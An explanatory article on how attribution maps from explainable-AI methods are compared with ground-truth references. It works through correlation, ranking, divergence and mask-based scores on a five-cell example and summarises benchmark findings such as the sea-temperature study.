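# Correlation and other agreement scores for comparing attribution maps with ground truth

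## What is an attribution map compared with?

An attribution map is a grid of numbers, one for each cell of a model's input, that states how much each cell contributed to the model's output. In an image classifier the cells are pixels, and the map usually appears as a heatmap over the picture. In a climate model they may be squares on the globe. Researchers use such maps to check, for example, whether a neural network that detects tumours relies on the tumour or on some mark at the edge of the scan. Dozens of methods for making them exist, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (Rank correlation compares the order of the values and ignores their size; 1 means the same order.)

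Disagreement between attribution maps does not show which one is better. Researchers therefore set up cases where they know or assume the correct values, and score each attribution map against a reference map of those values. The reference counts as ground truth if it follows from how they built the data or the function. A common score is the Pearson correlation, which ranges from -1 to 1. It pairs each cell's value in the attribution map with the same cell's value in the reference and measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. The significance of a high score depends greatly on where the reference came from.

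### Attribution and sensitivity

For example, a model could compute 2 × top left + 5 × top right − 1 × bottom left from a four-pixel image, ignoring the bottom right pixel. With the brightness values below, the output is 6 + 0 − 1 = 5.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Attribution | 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 2 | 5 | −1 | 0 |

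A pixel's attribution is what it contributed to the 5, and its sensitivity is how much the output would change per unit of added brightness. The top right pixel is black and contributed nothing, yet the output is more sensitive to it than to any other pixel. Both rows are correct, but their Pearson correlation is only 0.22, so a perfect sensitivity map would score poorly against the attributions.

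*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) gives a clearer example, the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0, 0). The slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but sin(0) adds 0 to the output and cos(0) adds 1, so x₁ has the higher sensitivity and x₂ the higher attribution. The units also differ, since attribution has the units of the output and sensitivity has units of output per unit of input. Sensitivity can also be zero where the function is flat, even if the input has contributed to the output. In an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant as the input increases to 2. The slope at 2 is zero, although the input accounts for the entire rise.

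That rise has a starting point, and every attribution needs one. It is usually called the baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. Many methods aim for attributions that sum to the output minus the output at the baseline, which Sarpong and Commey call completeness. The four-pixel map does this with a black image as baseline. The sine and cosine example counts from an output of zero instead. With the input (0, 0) as baseline, both contributions would be 0, because the input would be the same as the baseline. The choice of baseline can change which regions a map highlights. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicts global temperature from a yearly temperature map. Its attributions spread over the tropics and subtropics when measured from 0°C, but highlight land and midlatitude ocean when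 measured from the average of 1850–1880. A map can therefore score lower against a reference made with a different baseline, even if the map contains no error.

Higgs and colleagues also measured how much the correlation drops when a method is compared with a mismatched reference. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a toy model of chaotic weather, and used the equations to derive separate references for sensitivity and for attribution. When they compared absolute values, methods correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for their own family (one variant aside) and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one, so each reference is ground truth only for the family of methods it matches.

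### Four kinds of reference map

The cleanest reference maps come from a function that the researcher wrote. If the output is a sum with one term per input cell, Y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C_d(x_d), then the contribution of cell i is C_i(x_i). Mamalakis and colleagues built a sea-temperature benchmark on this principle and later applied it to 65 × 65 pixel images containing square and circular outlines. The task is to decide which shape covers more area. Each pixel of a square contributes +1, each pixel of a circle −1, and each background pixel 0.

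The attribution map describes the trained network, while the reference describes the function that the network was supposed to learn. For this reason, Mamalakis and colleagues trained on 450,000 images, until the network classified slightly over 99% of test images correctly. But high accuracy is only partial evidence that a network has learned the intended function. The Lorenz-63 network accounted for 99.99% of the variance in its test data, but its explanations differed most from the equations in the calm regions where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well.

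A researcher can avoid the gap by deriving the reference from the trained model itself. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes what generated the data from what the model uses, and builds references for the model. The method removes one part of a synthetic bird, such as the wings, and records the change in the output, g = f(x) − f(x without the wings). It assigns the value g to every pixel of the wings. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble ones the network was trained on. Agreement with such a reference is evidence about the model even when the model is mediocre.

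Removing one part at a time can miss parts that matter, though. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two cells is bright, and both are. Removing either cell alone doesn't change the output, so both would get a score of 0, even though the output depends entirely on them.

Exact Shapley values deal with this. They come from cooperative game theory, and credit each cell with the average change in the output when that cell joins a group of other cells. The average covers every possible group, with weights that depend on the group's size:

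φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of cells, S runs over all groups that leave out cell i, and v(S) is the output when only the cells in S are present. In the two-cell example, each cell gets ½. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) uses exact Shapley values as a reference and scores attributions by their Pearson correlation with those values. The number of groups doubles with each added cell, from 16 for four pixels to 2 to the power of 4,225 for an image of 65 × 65 pixels. Exact values are therefore practical only for small inputs, unless the function has a form that simplifies the calculation.

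Exact Shapley values also depend on what it means for a cell to be absent. One option fills in absent cells independently of those present, which Liu and colleagues call "true to the model". The other fills them in with values that usually accompany the present cells, which they call "true to the data". This second option tends to spread credit over correlated cells, including cells that the model never uses. The choice matters for images because neighbouring pixels are usually correlated. A high correlation with Shapley values shows that a method approximates them well under one particular choice.

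A mask is a simpler reference map with only two values, important and not important, and it usually marks an object. Whether it is ground truth depends on how the object got into the image. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) pastes coloured circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and another benchmark plants tetrominoes, which are shapes made of four joined squares. The six Waldo classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background carries no information about the class, and attribution placed there is an error. The mask still marks slightly too much as important, because it includes the whole interior of each shape, while a network could tell a filled square from a filled triangle by the corners alone.

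Annotated objects in natural images are a weaker standard. If photographs of one bird species always show trees, a classifier may use the trees, and an outline of the bird won't mark the evidence it used. Mamalakis and colleagues had expert-drawn maps of atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) but declined to treat them as ground truth because the network may use information outside the outlines.

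An attribution map can agree with an annotation of an object even if the model didn't use that object. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain-tumour classifier with an added objective that keeps its heatmaps consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. The share of heatmaps that peaked inside the radiologists' tumour outline rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of total heat inside it rose from 11% to 18%. But tests of how much the classifier relied on the highlighted regions found no consistent gain. Earlier work had shown that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour.

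Attribution maps are also compared with maps of human attention, which are even further removed from the model. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) compared seven attribution methods with gaze recordings from people trying to identify the architectural style of Mexican buildings in photographs. Average Pearson correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.49. The paper calls agreement with human gaze plausibility and reports it separately from faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what drives the model's output. The paper's own class-specific method happened to do best on both. But *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications, stresses that the two need not correlate, and that a strange-looking heatmap may come from a bad explanation or from a bad model.

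An attribution map can agree with human attention without being faithful to the model. Domeniconi and colleagues give an example in which every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, and the model learns to detect the cross. A faithful map would highlight the cross, which is what a hospital most needs to see, but it would score badly against the gaze of people looking for tumours.

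### Graded values and signs

The scores that make sense depend on whether the reference is graded, with many levels of importance, or a mask. They also depend on whether its values are signed, where a negative value means that the cell lowered the output.

| Reference map | Levels | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Square and circular outlines | +1, 0 and −1 | Yes |
| Synthetic bird parts | Graded between parts, equal within a part | Possible |
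| Exact Shapley values | Fully graded | Yes |
| Planted or annotated object | Two | No |
| Density of human gaze | Fully graded | No |

A mask doesn't show which of the important cells matters most. If a map gives the corners of a planted square more weight than its interior, its Pearson correlation with the mask falls, even if the corners did matter more. Scores that only sort cells into two groups suit a mask better, and so do shares, such as the fraction of attribution inside it. Comparing sizes or ranks makes sense when the reference is graded. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, criticised earlier image benchmarks for checking only the position or the sign of an attribution. In their own images, the label is a weighted combination of how often each of three patterns occurs, and the weights, 0.55, 0.27 and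 0.18, become the reference values of the pixels in each pattern.

Signs are easily lost because some methods return only positive values and many researchers take absolute values before they plot or score a map. For the square and circular outlines, absolute values turn the reference into a mask in which squares and circles are both 1, so a map that confuses evidence for "more squares" with evidence against it can get a perfect score. Higgs and colleagues found that telling methods apart depended heavily on signs. Sensitivity maps and maps that multiply the sensitivity by the input, or do something close to it, had correlations between −0.08 and 0.02 when signs were kept and up to 0.35 when they were removed. A gaze reference has no negative values, so researchers have to decide whether to treat a cell that counted against the prediction as attended to or drop it.

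### Tests that alter the input

Faithfulness tests change the input and measure how the model's output responds, so they need no reference map. A deletion test removes pixels in order of their attribution, highest first, and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. Akter and colleagues ran both tests on the tumour classifier. With the added training objective, the insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score, where lower is better, worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A third test, which removes whole regions, gave 0.57 with and without the objective.

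Some of these tests report a correlation, which a reader can easily mistake for agreement with a reference. One such test is based on Sensitivity-n, a property that Ancona and colleagues (2017) named in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. It requires the attributions of any n cells to sum to the change in output when those cells are removed. In the four-pixel image, the two left-hand pixels have attributions of 6 and −1, and blacking out both lowers the output by 5. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied has this property for every n unless the model behaves linearly, so in practice the test measures how closely a method satisfies it. The standard version that *AttributionLab* (2023) describes picks N pixels at random and records their summed attribution and the change in output. It repeats this 100 times,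 and the score is the Pearson correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 changes in output. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) gives much the same recipe under the name fidelity. The score is not a correlation between two maps, because each pair of values belongs to a random set of pixels rather than to a single cell.

The score that Liu and colleagues call faithfulness correlates each feature's attribution with the size of the change in output when that feature alone is removed. Laid out as a grid, these changes would be nearly the same kind of reference as the one for the synthetic birds. In practice, removal is more trustworthy with the birds because the network had trained on pictures with missing parts. In an ordinary photograph, a patch of grey pixels may itself affect the output, and the result depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing pixels.

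Some of these tests can also give good scores to uninformative maps. Average Drop multiplies the image by the attribution map and measures how much confidence the model loses. Domeniconi and colleagues tested a map with the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels, and it scored about as well as the real methods, presumably because multiplying an image by 0.5 only dims it.

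## How is agreement between two maps calculated?

Most scores compare the two maps as lists of values. A program reads the cells of both maps in the same order and pairs the values. For instance, the attribution map of the four-pixel image becomes (6, 0, −1, 0). *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) applies the Pearson formula to such lists, which it calls "heatmap vectors", to compare the heatmaps of compressed models with those of the originals. The reading order doesn't affect the score as long as both maps share it, because the formulas use only the pairs. Earth mover's distance and SSIM are exceptions because they also use the cells' positions.

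The lists need the same length and one value per cell, so researchers may have to choose how to resize maps or combine values. Grad-CAM, a popular method that works on a late layer of the network, produces a coarse map that researchers enlarge to the size of the image. Many other methods give three values per pixel, one for each colour channel. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests ten ways of combining these values and finds no consensus in the literature on which to use. For a pixel with channel values 3, −2 and −1, the sum is 0, the largest absolute value is 3 and the sum of squares is 14. For each attribution method, the paper reports the results from the highest-scoring option, so these are best-case results.

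The scores below all use the same two maps of five cells.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Attribution | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The attribution map ranks the right two cells highest, but in the wrong order. It also gives some credit to cell 4, which contributed nothing. Cells 3 and 5 are exactly right.

### Pearson correlation

With a for the attribution values, b for the reference values and a bar for a mean, the formula is

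r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² ]

Both maps in the example have a mean of 1. Subtract it from every value, then multiply the two results for each cell:

| Cell | Reference minus mean | Attribution minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The products add up to 10. The squares add up to 16 for the reference column and 10 for the attribution column, so r = 10 / √(16 × 10) = 0.79.

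A cell raises the score if its value is above the mean in both maps or below the mean in both. The largest product here comes from cell 5, which has negative values, not from the most important cell. Cell 3 also raises the score, although its value is 0 in both maps, because 0 is below the mean. Agreement about unimportant cells therefore counts towards a Pearson correlation, and most cells in a typical image are unimportant.

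### Spearman and Kendall

Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The lowest value gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on, and tied values each get the average of the ranks they occupy. The two zeros in the reference occupy ranks 2 and 3, so each gets 2.5.

| Cell | Reference rank | Attribution rank | Reference rank minus 3 | Attribution rank minus 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
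| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The mean rank is 3. The products of the two maps' deviations from this mean add up to 8.5, and the squared deviations add up to 9.5 for one map and 10 for the other, which gives a correlation of 8.5 / √(9.5 × 10) = 0.87.

Spearman is higher than Pearson because the biggest error in the attribution map affects a cell's value more than its rank. Cell 1 has half the value it should have, but it has only swapped ranks with cell 2. Textbooks often give a shortcut for Spearman, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a cell's two ranks and n is the number of cells. Here it gives 0.875 instead of 0.872 because it is exact only when there are no ties.

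Ties can have a much larger effect than that. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) built synthetic tasks with 20 input features and calculated a Spearman correlation for each test case before averaging. In the linear task, 15 of the 20 features are noise with a true attribution of exactly 0. Suppose a method ranks the other five at the top in the correct order and gives the noise features tiny but unequal values. Its Spearman correlation is then only 0.76, because the method ranks the 15 noise features while the reference ties them. The best method in this task averaged 0.71, which is close to this practical maximum.

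Kendall correlation counts pairs of cells. A pair agrees if the cell with the higher value in one map also has the higher value in the other. Five cells make ten pairs. Eight agree, one disagrees (cells 1 and 2) and one is tied in the reference (cells 3 and 4). The version called tau-b corrects for ties:

τ_b = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs untied in the attribution × pairs untied in the reference)

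This gives (8 − 1) / √(10 × 9) = 0.74. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI models, instead divides by the number of agreeing and disagreeing pairs. This leaves out the tied pair altogether and gives 7/9, or 0.78. A paper that reports "Kendall's tau" should therefore state which version it uses.

Without ties, Kendall's tau is easy to interpret. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* gives the example of a tau of 0.60, which means that 80% of pairs agree and 20% disagree. The same paper notes that Kendall usually takes less extreme values than Spearman. The Kendall value of 0.74 here therefore does not indicate worse agreement than the Spearman value of 0.87, since both summarize the same pair of rankings.

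### Cosine similarity and average error

Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between the two arrows:

cos = Σaᵢbᵢ / √( Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ² )

In the example, cosine similarity is 15 / √(15 × 21) = 0.85. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proves that Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two lists after subtracting each list's mean. Here, every sum in the cosine formula is 5 larger than its counterpart in the Pearson formula (15 against 10 on top, 15 against 10 and 21 against 16 below) because both maps have a mean of 1. So cosine similarity is higher partly because both maps are positive on average. Cosine similarity also leaves zeros unchanged, so cell 3, which is 0 in both maps, adds nothing to the sums. This suits attributions better than Pearson does if zero really means "no contribution".

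None of these four scores requires the values themselves to be equal. Two simple error measures do:

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|

mean squared error = (1/n) Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

The errors in the example are −2, 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the mean absolute error is 4/5 = 0.8 and the mean squared error is 6/5 = 1.2. Squaring gives more weight to large errors, so cell 1 accounts for half of the absolute error but two thirds of the squared error. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (Amorim, Abreu and colleagues, 2023) omits the absolute value bars from its formula for mean absolute error, presumably by mistake. Without them, the formula gives the five-cell map a perfect score of 0, because the positive and negative errors cancel.

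Error measures make sense only if both maps have the same units, and many attribution methods return values on an arbitrary scale. Researchers often rescale such maps before comparing them, but the error then depends on how they rescale. An error of 0.8 is also hard to judge without knowing how large the reference values are. *XU-RS* (2026) therefore divides the distance between two attribution lists by the length of one of them, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / √Σbᵢ². For the five cells this is √6 / √21 = 0.53, so the error is about half as large as the reference. To check whether repeated calculations of the same attributions agree, *XU-RS* requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 and a relative distance of at most 0.10. The two requirements complement each other because if one map had exactly double the values of the other, their cosine would be 1, but their relative distance would be 1 or 0.5, depending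 on which map is in the denominator.

### Maps as shares of a total

Histogram intersection, usually called SIM, and Kullback-Leibler divergence come from comparing distributions. They ask how each map divides a fixed total among the cells. If P is the attribution map and Q the reference map, both in this form, then

SIM = Σ min(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

KL = Σ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ / Pᵢ)

SIM measures how much the two maps overlap, from 0 for maps that share no cell to 1 for identical maps. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much information is lost by using P in place of Q. It is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit.

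SIM and Kullback-Leibler divergence both need values that sum to one. Otherwise an attribution map with a huge value in every cell would have a perfect SIM, because the smaller of the two values would always be the reference's. For Kullback-Leibler divergence, if Q sums to one and P is twice Q, the formula gives −0.69, which is better than the 0 of a perfect match. The values also need to be non-negative, since a negative share of a total has no clear meaning and the logarithm of a negative ratio doesn't exist.

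Gaze maps naturally have this form or come close to it, but signed attribution maps must be converted. There are at least three ways to do this: setting negative values to 0, taking absolute values, or adding a constant so that the lowest value becomes 0. Each value is then divided by the map's total. The results for the five cells are below, with the Pearson correlation of the converted maps for comparison.

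| Conversion | Reference before division | Attribution before division | SIM | KL | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negatives set to 0 | 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 3, 0, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Absolute values | 4, 2, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 3, 0, 1, 1 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Constant added | 5, 3, 1, 1, 0 | 3, 4, 1, 2, 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The same two maps can have a SIM of 0.67 or 0.80, and a divergence of 0.33 or 0.10, depending on how they are converted. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares attribution maps with human gaze, warns that the conversion determines which properties of the explanation are kept in the comparison.

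Setting negatives to 0 removes cell 5 from the comparison, so an attribution of −50 there would get the same score as the correct −1. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so an attribution of +1 in cell 5 would get the same score as −1. Katakam takes absolute values of both the attributions and the true values, so even the Spearman correlations in that benchmark ignore signs.

Adding a constant keeps the order of the values but moves the zero. Cells 3 and 4 contributed nothing, yet each gets 10% of the total in the converted reference. A strongly negative cell makes this much worse. If cell 5 were −10 in both maps, every other cell would rise by 10, and both maps would be nearly even across the first four cells. SIM would rise to 0.96, although the errors in those cells would be the same as before.

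Zeros cause a separate problem for Kullback-Leibler divergence. With negatives set to 0, cell 4 holds a sixth of the attribution map's total and none of the reference's. In the usual direction, with the reference as Q, that cell has a weight of 0 and adds nothing to the sum. With the roles swapped, its term is (1/6) × ln((1/6) / 0), which is infinite. Programs avoid this by adding a tiny constant, but the constant then largely determines the score. The swapped comparison gives 5.68 with the MIT Saliency Benchmark's constant, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and 0.82 with a constant of 0.001.

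In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) scored simple baseline maps against the gaze of many viewers on 300 photographs. A map of a single viewer's gaze had an average divergence of 6.19, while a completely uniform map had 2.09, where lower is better. The single viewer's map did far worse than a map with no information because one person never looks at most of the picture. By Pearson correlation, the single viewer's map did better, at 0.53 against 0 for the uniform map.

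*Bridging Human and Model Attention* uses a score based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, a variant of Kullback-Leibler divergence that compares each map with the average of the two. It is symmetric, and it stays finite because the average is never 0 where either map is above 0. For the five cells, with negatives set to 0, the divergence is 0.09 in both directions.

### Scores for masks

Three scores are common when the reference is a mask.

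The area under the ROC curve (AUC) depends only on the order of the attributions. As a threshold falls from the highest attribution to the lowest, the curve plots the share of important cells above it against the share of unimportant cells above it. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random important cell has a higher attribution than a random unimportant one, with ties counted as half. A random order gives an AUC of about 0.5.

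Top-k overlap takes the k cells with the highest attribution and gives the fraction that fall inside the mask, where k is usually the number of cells in the mask. The *CLEVR-XAI* paper calls it relevance rank accuracy. It also proposes relevance mass accuracy, the share of total attribution inside the mask:

mass share = Σ(attribution inside the mask) / Σ(attribution everywhere)

Applying these scores to the five cells requires deciding which reference values count as important. Amorim and colleagues faced the same choice because their reference was a graded heatmap, so they had to set a threshold before calculating an AUC. Here are two reasonable options, with negative attributions set to 0 for the mass share.

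| Mask | AUC | Top-k overlap | Mass share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 1 and 2 (all positive values) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Cell 1 only (the highest value) | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

With the first mask, AUC and top-k overlap are perfect, although cells 1 and 2 are in the wrong order and cell 4 has an attribution it shouldn't have. Cell 4's attribution lowers only the mass share. With the second mask, swapping the top two cells reduces top-k overlap to 0 but makes only one of the four comparisons in AUC wrong.

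The mass share needs non-negative values for much the same reason as SIM. If the −1 in cell 5 were not set to 0, the share for the first mask would be (2 + 3) / (2 + 3 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1. The misplaced +1 and the correct −1 would cancel, and the map would look perfect. Taking absolute values instead gives 0.71, and squaring gives 0.87.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, try to keep the signs. Their score averages the share of positive attribution inside the mask with the share of negative attribution outside it. In the example, these shares are 5/6 and 1, so the score is 0.92. This assumes that evidence against the prediction should lie outside the marked object, which may not be true of a real model. Methods that return only positive values can't score above 0.5, because their second share is 0. On chest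 X-rays, Grad-CAM scored 0.12 with one of the networks and the gradient-based methods scored 0.50. But a score of 0.12 means about 24% of Grad-CAM's attribution lay inside the mask, whereas a map with random signs and positions would score 0.50.

Other mask scores are variations on these. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), a software package for testing attributions on time series, includes the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of selected cells that are important against the share of important cells that are selected. It also includes a score borrowed from eye-tracking, where it is called normalised scanpath saliency (NSS). NSS subtracts the attribution map's mean from each value, divides by the map's standard deviation, and averages the results over the important cells. For the first mask, this gives (2.5 − 1) / 1.41 = 1.06.

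Pearson correlation also works when one map is a mask, and it is then a rescaled NSS. If p is the fraction of cells that the mask marks as important, then r = NSS × √(p / (1 − p)). In the example p is 0.4, so r = 1.06 × 0.82 = 0.87. The two scores always rank attribution maps the same way on a given mask, but their averages over images with masks of different sizes can rank methods differently.

### When both maps are binary

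Sometimes researchers turn the attribution map into a mask as well, by marking every cell above some threshold. Pearson, Spearman and Kendall's tau-b then all give the same number, the phi coefficient:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √( n₁. × n₀. × n.₁ × n.₀ )

Here n₁₁ is the number of cells that both maps mark, n₀₀ the number that neither marks, n₁₀ the number that only the reference marks, and n₀₁ the number that only the attribution map marks. The four terms under the root are the numbers of marked and unmarked cells in the reference, then in the attribution map.

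Marking all positive values in the example gives (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for the reference and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) for the attribution map. Two cells are marked in both, two in neither, and one in the attribution map only. So φ = (2 × 2 − 0 × 1) / √(2 × 3 × 3 × 2) = 4/6 = 0.67.

*smartcor* (2026) proves that Pearson reduces to this formula. It follows that Spearman does too, because a map with only two values has only two ranks. In the reference, the marked cells have rank 4.5 and the others have rank 2. Replacing 1 and 0 with these ranks doesn't affect a Pearson correlation, because the higher label stays higher.

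For Kendall, a pair of cells agrees only if both maps mark one of the cells and neither marks the other. There are n₁₁ × n₀₀ such pairs. A pair disagrees if each map marks a different cell, which happens in n₁₀ × n₀₁ pairs. A pair is untied in a map if the map marks exactly one of its cells, so there are n₁. × n₀. untied pairs in the reference and n.₁ × n.₀ in the attribution map. Putting these counts into the tau-b formula gives φ. The version without a tie correction differs from the other scores and would give 4/4 = 1 here, despite the extra cell.

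Reporting all three correlations for two masks therefore gives no more information than reporting one. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) cautions that the highest and lowest possible values of φ depend on how many cells each map marks. With two marked cells in the reference and three in the attribution map, φ can be at most 0.67. φ is undefined if either map marks every cell or none.

### Inputs, ranges and best values

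Scores on different scales aren't comparable, even for the same maps. In the gaze study by Ayyar and colleagues, the class-specific method had an average SIM of 0.67, a Pearson correlation of 0.49, an AUC of 0.81 and an NSS of 1.13 on the photographs of Mexican buildings. The last column below gives the results for the five cells, with cells 1 and 2 as the mask and negative values set to 0 for SIM, Kullback-Leibler divergence and the mass share.

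| Score | Inputs | Range | Best value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | Two maps, signs allowed, neither constant | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Spearman | As for Pearson, but uses only the order | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Kendall's tau-b | As for Spearman | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Cosine similarity | Two maps, signs allowed, neither all zero | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Mean absolute error | Two maps in the same units | 0 upwards | 0 | 0.8 |
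| Mean squared error | Two maps in the same units | 0 upwards | 0 | 1.2 |
| SIM | Two non-negative maps that each sum to one | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | As for SIM, with one map named as the reference | 0 upwards | 0 | 0.33 |
| AUC | Attribution map and mask | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Top-k overlap | Attribution map and mask | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Mass share | Non-negative attribution map and mask | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
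| NSS | Attribution map that is not constant, and mask | Depends on the mask | Higher is better | 1.06 |
| Phi coefficient | Two masks, neither constant | −1 to 1 at most | 1, if both mark equally many cells | 0.67 |

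## What has correlation shown where the true attributions are known?

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural network attribution methods for problems in geoscience*, built the sea-temperature benchmark that later work on correlation scores followed. Each input is a global map of how far sea surface temperatures are from normal in one month. It has 458 cells, one for each 10° × 10° patch of ocean. The researchers drew a million maps at random, with the same correlations between cells as in real observations, so that warm patches have realistic shapes and distant regions can warm and cool together.

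The output represents the climate of some region. It is the sum of one function per cell, so each function's value is that cell's true contribution. Each function is piecewise linear, with six segments of random slope, and equals zero at the normal temperature, which serves as the baseline. Neighbouring cells have similar functions.

Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. On the remaining 100,000 it accounted for slightly over 99% of the variance in the output. They then explained its predictions with eight attribution methods and calculated the Pearson correlation with the true contributions for each test map. Six of the methods keep the signs of their values:

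| Method | Value given to a cell | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output with respect to the cell | About 0 |
| Smooth Gradient | The same slope, averaged over noisy copies of the input | About 0 |
| Input × Gradient | Slope times the cell's value | About 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | Cell's value times the average slope between the baseline and the input | About 0.8 |
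| Occlusion-1 | Drop in the output when the cell is set to zero | About 0.8 |
| LRP-z | Cell's share of the output, passed back through the network layer by layer | About 0.8 |

The four methods that scored 0.8 all in effect multiply the input by some version of the slope, so their scores are not independent successes. In a network of this type, Input × Gradient and LRP-z give identical maps.

### Why an exact slope can miss the contributions

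Gradient and Smooth Gradient measure sensitivity, and they may have measured it well despite scoring near zero. For example, if the output is 2x₁ + x₂ and each cell is one degree too warm or too cold, the slopes are always 2 and 1, and the Gradient method gets them exactly right.

| x₁ | x₂ | Slopes | Contributions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2, 1 | 2, −1 | 1 |
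| −1 | 1 | 2, 1 | −2, 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 2, 1 | −2, −1 | −1 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the mean correlation is 0. Two cells can only give a correlation of 1 or −1, but positive and negative correlations also cancel in large maps. If a map is reversed, so that warm cells become equally cold and cold cells equally warm, every contribution to a linear output changes sign while the slopes stay the same, so the correlation changes sign too. In the benchmark, a map and its reverse are equally likely. The benchmark's functions aren't linear, so the slopes also change, but they are random and as often negative as positive, so the mean stays close to zero.

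The result therefore depends on the choice of temperature scale. If the inputs were temperatures in kelvin, with 0 K as the baseline, every cell would have a value near 290. Contributions to a linear output would then be almost proportional to the slopes, so the Gradient method would correlate almost perfectly with the contributions.

### A method that loses the signs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the prediction, dividing each neuron's share of it among the neurons that feed that neuron, until the shares reach the input cells. One popular rule, with the settings α = 1 and β = 0, divides the share only among the neuron's positive inputs. Shares then can't change sign on the way down, so every nonzero value in the map has the same sign as the prediction.

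The rule does not reliably pick out the cells that supported the prediction. In an example from Mamalakis and colleagues, it marked the whole Atlantic as positive, although the Atlantic had lowered the output. This is probably because a cell can influence the output along several paths through the network. Suppose cell A adds 2 along one path and subtracts 3 along another, while cell B adds 4 along a single path. The output is 3, and the true contributions are −1 and 4. The rule ignores the path that subtracts and divides the 3 between the other two paths in the ratio 2 to 4, so A gets 1 and B gets 2. In a linear model, where each cell has only one path, the researchers found that the rule marked only cells with positive contributions.

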